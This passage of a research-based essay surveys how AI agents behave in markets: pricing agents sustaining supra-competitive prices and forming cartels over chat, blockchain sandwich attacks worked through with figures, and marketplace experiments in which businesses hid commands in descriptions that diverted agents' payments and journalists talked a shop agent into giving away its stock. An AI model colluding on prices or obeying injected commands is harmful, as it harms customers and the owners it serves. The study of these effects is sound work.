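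Later work found that such collusion can be fragile. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, mostly used a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters. The competitive price for two sellers was $1.47 and the monopoly price $1.92. Two agents with prompts that told them to value future profits settled at about $1.80, after 195 rounds on average. The researchers then varied the sellers:

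| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two agents that value only immediate profit | About 0% |
| One patient agent and one that values only immediate profit | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one of which can't see the other's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one program like those of Calvano and colleagues | 2–8% |
| One patient agent with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion | 21% |
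| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

When one agent couldn't see its competitor's past prices, it kept its own price at about $1.60 and didn't respond to the competitor's attempts to raise it. The competitor stopped trying and undercut it at $1.55. Using models of different sizes didn't help customers, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. A few tests with GPT-5-mini supported the main findings, but a market of more capable agents might behave differently.

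Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most conventional learning algorithms ended up near the competitive price. Language models that read the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Other agents read a summary of their own past profits and, every 25 rounds, set the probability of charging each price. Prices moved towards the competitive level when these agents competed with each other. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from seeing the competitor's prices.

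Hiding prices from one seller doesn't always bring prices down to cost. When Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw both sellers' prices with one that didn't, the first could hold a high price while the second learned to charge slightly less, leaving both prices above cost.

Visible prices can also help algorithms reach competitive prices faster. Some of the conventional algorithms used the competitor's price to calculate what they would have earned at every other price. Pairs of these reached the competitive region within 10,000 rounds, while pairs that learned only from their own profits took a median of about 600,000. These algorithms adjust to what has paid well so far, whereas a language model may pass up a profitable price cut because it expects the competitor to retaliate. Only an agent that looks ahead in this way can use visible prices to support collusion.

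### What readable code would add

The sellers in these studies saw at most each other's prices. If Carly's agent could also read the code of Bob's agent and see that it would match any price cut, Carly's agent wouldn't need to start a price war to find out. The two stations could charge high prices from the first day, and under the folk theorem for programs they could do so even if they competed only once. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2015 argument by Salcedo that algorithms will inevitably collude if each can periodically decode the others while the others stay unchanged. They consider its practical relevance controversial because it depends on that assumption.

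Agents that can talk may be able to collude without seeing each other's code. The forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes simulated auctions in which agents could use a chat channel. Models from every major developer used it to form cartels and set minimum prices, although their only instruction was to maximise profit. Sellers could also buy their agents from the same company, and Hadfield and Koh point out that a vendor might profit from selling agents that are good at keeping prices high.

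Readable code could help the authorities too. Clark and Ershov explain that competition law mostly targets explicit communication, partly because human colluders keep their rules in their heads. An algorithm's rules are in its code, so a regulator could prohibit some of them, or test the algorithm in simulated markets to see whether it punishes price cuts. A language model's pricing rule may not appear in any line of code. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors must look beyond the model and its prompt to how a firm deploys it, including what data it receives and how often it acts.

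### Contracts that anyone can read

A public blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. A smart contract on it is a public commitment, because anyone can read the code and the contract's owner can't change it later unless the code allows it. Like escrow, the contract can hold what both sides offer and release it all together. This makes the exchange *atomic*, meaning that either every step happens or none does.

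Traders can even trade with a contract instead of another person. A *pool* is a contract that holds two assets and sells one for the other at a price set by a public formula. A common formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool holds $100,000 and 100,000 tokens, and Bob spends $10,000 on tokens. The pool then holds $110,000, so it must have 10,000,000,000 / 110,000 ≈ 90,909 tokens left. Bob receives the other 9,091.

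### An order caught in a sandwich

Bob's order doesn't go through immediately. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, it traditionally waited in a public queue until somebody included it in the next batch of transactions, called a *block*. Anyone who saw it there could work out how it would move the price. In a *sandwich attack*, a trader buys just before Bob and sells just after him:

| Step | Dollars in the pool | Tokens in the pool | Result |
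|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 100,000 | |
| Attacker spends $10,000 | 110,000 | 90,909 | Attacker gets 9,091 tokens |
| Bob spends $10,000 | 120,000 | 83,333 | Bob gets 7,576 tokens |
| Attacker sells 9,091 tokens | 108,197 | 92,424 | Attacker gets $11,803 |

Ignoring fees, the attacker makes $1,803 and Bob gets 17% fewer tokens. The pool has followed its rules exactly.

Bob can limit his loss by stating a minimum, such as 9,000 tokens, below which the trade doesn't happen. The attacker can then spend only about $528 before Bob's order fails, and makes about $110. But this minimum is effectively Bob's reservation price, and an attacker who can read it knows how far the price can move before his order fails. If he sets the minimum too close to what he would get at the current price, an ordinary price movement will cancel his order.

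*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes an attack on 10 May 2025. A trader spent 0.83 ether, Ethereum's currency, on a token called RATO. An attacker bought 319 million RATO just before the trade and sold them just after it, gaining about $128 before fees. The trader received 157 million RATO instead of 167 million. The paper's data include more than 4,400 such attacks a day between October 2022 and September 2024.

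### Moving orders out of sight

Traders have responded by hiding their orders. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) found in *No Place to Hide* that the share of Ethereum token trades passing through the public queue fell from 60% in mid-2023 to under 20% by mid-2026. Over those three years, they counted 1.79 million sandwich attacks on public orders and 30,607 on private ones. The second figure is probably too low, because it covers only attackers that specialised in private orders. Attacks on private orders also failed more often, because the attackers had less information about where an order would land.

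Private channels still leak information. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 2,932 attacks on private Ethereum orders in November and December 2024. The victims lost about $409,000, and the attackers made about $294,000.

Some leaks may come from services that show private orders to selected traders. These traders bid for the right to trade just after an order, and the customer receives part of the proceeds. One service reveals hints about each order along with a scrambled identifier, and another mixes real orders with decoys. Heimbach and colleagues note that a trader who watches both can match the identifiers, pick out the real orders and combine what the two services reveal. Of the victims they could trace to at least one such service, 28% appeared on both of these services. This overlap makes the method plausible but doesn't prove that the attackers used it.

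Losses were far larger on Solana, a blockchain that sends orders directly to the computers that will soon produce blocks. Heimbach and colleagues counted 28 million attacks there, which earned the attackers about $345 million after fees. At first, the attacks were concentrated in blocks from certain producers. After Solana's backers withdrew support from producers linked to them, the attacks continued at about 20,000 a day, with victims concentrated among users of a few trading apps. Orders may therefore have leaked before they reached a block producer.

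Encryption could hide an order from everyone until its place in the block is fixed, so traders wouldn't have to trust whoever runs a private channel, but it wouldn't hide a predictable trading pattern. On Base, another blockchain, three accounts sold a similar amount of the same currency about every two minutes, more than 230 times. An attacker made a gross profit of only $206 by trading around these sales, apparently without seeing any of the orders in advance. An AI agent that follows a simple schedule with larger sums would be a better target.

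### Visible rules and visible intentions

The atomic contract is a case of a visible rule supporting exchange, and the sandwiched order is a case of a visible intention being exploited, but the evidence only partly supports generalizing from them. Visible rules can also be exploited. The accounts on Base lost money because others could predict the rule they followed, and a pool's public formula lets an attacker calculate a sandwich precisely. Revealing an intention can also help a trader, as when other traders pay for the right to act after the order.

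A better predictor of whether visibility hurts a program is whether its action depends on what the other side does. An atomic contract releases a seller's token only if the buyer pays, so the buyer gains nothing from knowing this in advance. Bob's order to buy goes through at any price up to his limit, so an attacker who knows about it can make him pay more. Likewise, a program that ships only to cooperators is harder to exploit than one that always ships.

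But conditional rules protect only the people who use them. A petrol station that matches every price cut is following a conditional rule, which works best when its competitor knows about it. Drivers pay for this but aren't party to the arrangement, and hiding orders or making contracts atomic wouldn't help them. They would benefit more from limits on what competing sellers can see about each other. Keppo and colleagues' results support such limits, and the US Department of Justice targeted information-sharing in its case against RealPage, a company whose software helps landlords set rents. In Germany, however, drivers use the same price data to find cheap petrol, so it would be hard to hide the data from stations without also hiding it from drivers.

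## How well do whole markets of AI agents work?

Drivers who pay more because two petrol stations match each other's prices have no practical way to bargain with the stations. Each driver loses a few dollars a month, and organising thousands of them would cost more than they could save. AI agents might make this kind of bargaining cheap enough to be worthwhile.

### The hope of cheap bargaining

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle conflicts such as pollution through private deals if bargaining cost little. Suppose a bakery could earn an extra $10,000 a year by taking deliveries at 4 a.m., and the noise would cost each of its 100 neighbours $60. The bakery could compensate them all and have $4,000 left. But if reaching an agreement with each neighbour costs $50 in time and paperwork, bargaining costs $5,000 in total and the deal isn't worth making. It would be worth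 making if AI agents could do the same work for $1 per neighbour.

Shahidi and colleagues say such savings across the economy could amount to a "Coasean singularity". In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines a delivery truck whose agent either pays a small fee to use a street where a child has asthma or takes another route, whichever is cheaper.

Even when negotiating is easy, people can block a deal by holding out for more money. If the bakery needs all 100 neighbours to agree, each can demand more than $60. If they all ask for $110, the bill is $11,000 and the deal fails. Krier suggests that neighbours form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the answers into a single offer that pays everyone the same amount. Krier expects people to answer honestly, because exaggerating could make the deal fail and wouldn't increase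 their own payment.

But an equal payment has to satisfy the neighbour who minds the noise most. If one neighbour has a newborn baby and needs $150, everyone must get $150, and the $15,000 total prevents a deal that would do the neighbours only $6,090 of harm in all. That neighbour can also raise the payment by exaggerating. Paying each neighbour only what they asked for would lower the total, but it would give all of them a reason to exaggerate. Myerson and Satterthwaite found the same difficulty with one buyer and one seller, and easier communication doesn't remove it. Krier also proposes taxing people on the price they name, so that someone who blocks a building by valuing a house at $10 million pays tax on $10 million.

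*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) raises a broader objection, using a model in which firms automate too much because each firm's automation harms the others through the product market. Even if the firms could negotiate at no cost, each would still do better by automating, so they couldn't sustain an agreement to automate less. A binding contract that took effect only if every firm signed would remove the temptation to cheat, but any one firm could then hold out for better terms.

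### A market for real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents on a simpler task, selling things people no longer wanted. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee had $100 to spend, and an agent then traded for them on the company's messaging system without checking back. The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

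Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once and carried out the trades from only one. In that copy and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the remaining two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. Anthropic compared the prices of 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did.

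The participants didn't notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus agents' deals 4.05 on average and Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Twenty-eight people were represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they compared the two sets of trades without knowing which model had made them, 17 preferred Opus's trades and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily be due to chance.

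Agents told to bargain hard did not get significantly different prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices their owners had set. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the experiment shows little about how agents would behave towards strangers or firms trying to exploit them.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a sequel, examined how well agents knew what their owners wanted. Employees in six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to trade for another. The agents learned their owners' tastes in a five-minute chat. Their rankings of ten books matched their owners' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their owners, not because they traded badly. Letting the agents see more of each other wouldn't have fixed this, since an agent can't disclose a preference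 that its owner never mentioned.

### Too many restaurants

An agent also has to find someone to trade with. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where agents for 100 customers looked for meals or building work from agents for 300 businesses. The agents could search, send messages, make offers and pay.

Each customer wanted particular items and amenities. The experimenters valued a purchase at twice the items' average price if it included all of them, and at nothing otherwise. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $20 on average, in a restaurant with live music. That meal is worth $40 to the customer, so paying $18 for it gains $22, while paying $15 for the dish at a restaurant without music loses $15.

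When the search tool gave each agent the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. Agents that had to write their own searches did worse. The stronger models among them still did better than buying the cheapest matching dish without checking amenities, so asking businesses questions was useful.

Lengthening the list of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the longer list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its outcomes.

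The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, so a restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food. Depending on the model and the type of business, the agents chose the first offer 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors.

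Some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents with invented awards, fake reviews, alarming claims about competitors or hidden commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. Hidden commands often diverted every payment from GPT-4o and two small open models. All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may search and compare better. But agents in real use have remained open to persuasion. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked a shopkeeping agent into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

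### Trading without money

Suppose Bob has a battery and wants a screen, Carly has a screen and wants a keyboard, and Dev has a keyboard and wants a battery. No two of them can make a swap that gives both what they want. Bob could swap his battery for Dev's keyboard and then offer the keyboard to Carly, but he has to know what she wants and risk being left with a keyboard. If each of eight traders wants one other trader's item at random, the chance that the trader who has what Bob wants also wants what Bob has is one in seven. People solve this problem with money.

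Imas and Krishnan tested whether AI agents could manage without money. Each agent started with one good and wanted another. Barter worked in very small groups, but with 8 to 12 agents the success rate fell below 50%. A central planner improved the results only slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs also helped little, and the IOUs never began to circulate as money, although the agents said in conversation that this would be sensible. When Imas and Krishnan added an exchange where agents could bid for and offer goods using money, all the agents got what they wanted.

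The planner did poorly because of how it used the shared information, not because such information is useless in barter. Every agent could get its chosen good on the exchange, so a short conventional program that knew all their wants could have handed each good directly to the agent that wanted it. Money makes the task easier because an agent needs to know only the price of what it wants, not who wants what.

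Agents may also need something worth trading before they trade. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) found that agents in a world without production talked to each other and managed public goods, but made no substantive transfers among themselves.

### How agents compare with people

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, gave 216 people and several kinds of software the same trading game. Each game had three players, who each had ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had a private value for each of the other colours, between 10 cents and $1. In each of nine turns, one player offered chips of one colour for chips of another. Everyone could see who held which chips, but not what the chips were worth to other players.

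The researchers also wrote a program for this game alone. It tracked the valuations each opponent might have and ruled some out whenever that opponent accepted or refused a trade. The table shows the average share of the maximum gain that each group achieved.

| Traders | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
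| Specialised program | 74% | 80% | 73% |

GPT-4o did about as well as people, but it conceded more when trading. People usually offered about one chip for each chip they requested, while in accepted trades GPT-4o gave up about 1.7 chips for each one it received. In the three-colour game, GPT-4o gained an average of $0.44 from an accepted offer, compared with $1.21 for people and $3.17 for the specialised program, whose opponents often refused its offers. An owner who checked only the total gain would not see how readily GPT-4o conceded.

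Newer models can have the opposite problem. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by Vernon Smith with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, each of whom could trade one unit per round. Anyone could improve on the current best bid or ask, and a trade happened when the two met. The agents saw every earlier offer but not each other's price limits. In theory, six units should sell at about $2.00 each, for a total gain of $7.50.

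| Traders | Possible gains achieved, round 1 | Possible gains achieved, round 5 | Typical distance of prices from $2.00, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | $0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | $0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 91% | $0.23 |
| People in 1962 | Not measured | Not measured | $0.07 |

GPT-5.4 agents kept improving their offers by a cent at a time, and many ran out of turns without trading. In round 3, they made three trades on average, which would have achieved 80% of the possible gains if the buyers and sellers with the most to gain had made them. The markets achieved only 56% because the wrong agents made some of the trades. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better, so a model that holds out for a good price can make the market less efficient. Most of this loss falls on other traders, so an owner has no reason to consider it when choosing a model.

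### What transparency could change

Hidden valuations explain only part of these losses. In the chip game, the specialised program achieved 73–80% of the possible gains by inferring valuations from what other players accepted and refused. Revealing the valuations could therefore have added at most the remaining 20–27%. GPT-4o fell further short, partly because it made poor offers, which revealing the valuations alone might not correct.

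More information can make search and attention problems worse. An agent that does badly with 100 search results is unlikely to do better with 100 complete sets of records. It would benefit more from a good search tool that used those records to select three businesses. Messages that are easy to produce could add to the overload. Shahidi and colleagues point out that when AI makes job applications easy to write, employers receive so many that they struggle to find the right candidate.

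Transparency could stop some kinds of manipulation. If restaurants' awards carried a digital signature from whoever granted them, a customer's agent could ignore invented awards. Signatures wouldn't stop commands hidden in a text, though, because the agent has to read the text before it can judge it. Letting agents read each other's full records and code would also give attackers more places to hide commands.

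When agents differ in skill, the effect of transparency depends on what they reveal. If the participants in Project Deal had known which model represented each side, they could have asked for a better one. Showing the agents each other's price limits might have widened the gap between strong and weak agents, since strong models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment gained much more from learning hidden facts than a weak model did. The gap may shrink if everyone can afford the best agents. Shahidi and colleagues expect competition to keep the price of agents down because software is cheap to copy, but they say agents could cost more in high-stakes deals if their performance depends on how much computing power they use.

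### Rules that could help

Some of these problems have simple remedies. A marketplace could hold all offers for a minute and then show them to the customer's agent together. This might remove most of the advantage of answering first, because the stronger models in Magentic Marketplace hardly favoured any position when they chose from a list. Stock exchanges have faced a similar race for speed. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews markets that process orders in batches to end this race, though batching slows price discovery. To reduce spam, a marketplace could charge ten cents per offer. A serious seller would hardly notice the fee, but sending a million offers would cost $100,000.

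A neutral *mediator* can help agents that would otherwise clash. In the demand game, Bob's and Carly's agents might each claim $60 of $100 and get nothing. A mediator could toss a coin and tell one agent to claim $60 and the other $40. Neither can gain by disobeying, and each owner gets $50 on average. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) applies this method to two firms whose agents must use the same message format but prefer different ones.

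They also show how a mediator can change behaviour by promising a payment it never has to make. In their example, the first firm gets 5 and the second gets 3 if both agents use ordinary language. These payoffs are reversed if both use a structured format, and each firm loses 2 if the formats differ. If the mediator promises the first firm a bonus of 6 for using ordinary language when the second doesn't, the first firm will always use it. The second firm then does best to use it too, so the mediator pays nothing. This outcome favours the first firm, however, whereas the coin toss treats both equally.

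A mediator might also ban certain tools. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, one firm can give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool improves the firm's bargaining position but costs more than the extra surplus it creates. Banning it raises the two firms' total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47. The firm that would have used it gets 3.85 instead of 3.90, so it would oppose the ban unless the other firm compensated it.

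A mediator's goal matters as much as its information. A broker that maximises its own profit blocks worthwhile deals. Erdogan and colleagues told their mediator to maximise total gains. In simple markets, exact values helped this mediator but reduced gains when agents dealt with each other directly. A marketplace could therefore send exact values to such a mediator and only rankings to the other agents, though rankings may not be enough when there are many goods to trade.

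Agents could also make rankings more practical in markets that match people with jobs or homes. Good matching procedures have existed since the 1960s, but Shahidi and colleagues note that few markets use them because people would have to rank too many options. An agent could produce such a ranking from a conversation. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that language models came closest to the designer's intended outcome when the rules were *strategy-proof*, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. But a good match also depends on an accurate ranking, and the agents in Project Swap still disagreed with their owners on 39% of pairs.

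Binding contracts have had mixed results. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, agents negotiated their own contracts in forms ranging from ordinary language to formal code, but performed poorly when the two sides were in different positions. Outside enforcement may also be needed to protect customers. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites work by Syrnikov and others in which only strict enforcement of a market's rules curbed collusion between agents. It adds that most such experiments use small markets with fixed rules, often with only two agents.

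Companies are already building larger markets. Ramesh (2026), in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, reports that a cryptocurrency exchange launched one in June 2026 where AI agents can hire each other. Agents there make very small payments automatically and build lasting reputations. These reputations could make their promises more credible if owners can't simply replace an agent that has a bad record. According to Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before it sends its own agents to negotiate on customers' behalf.
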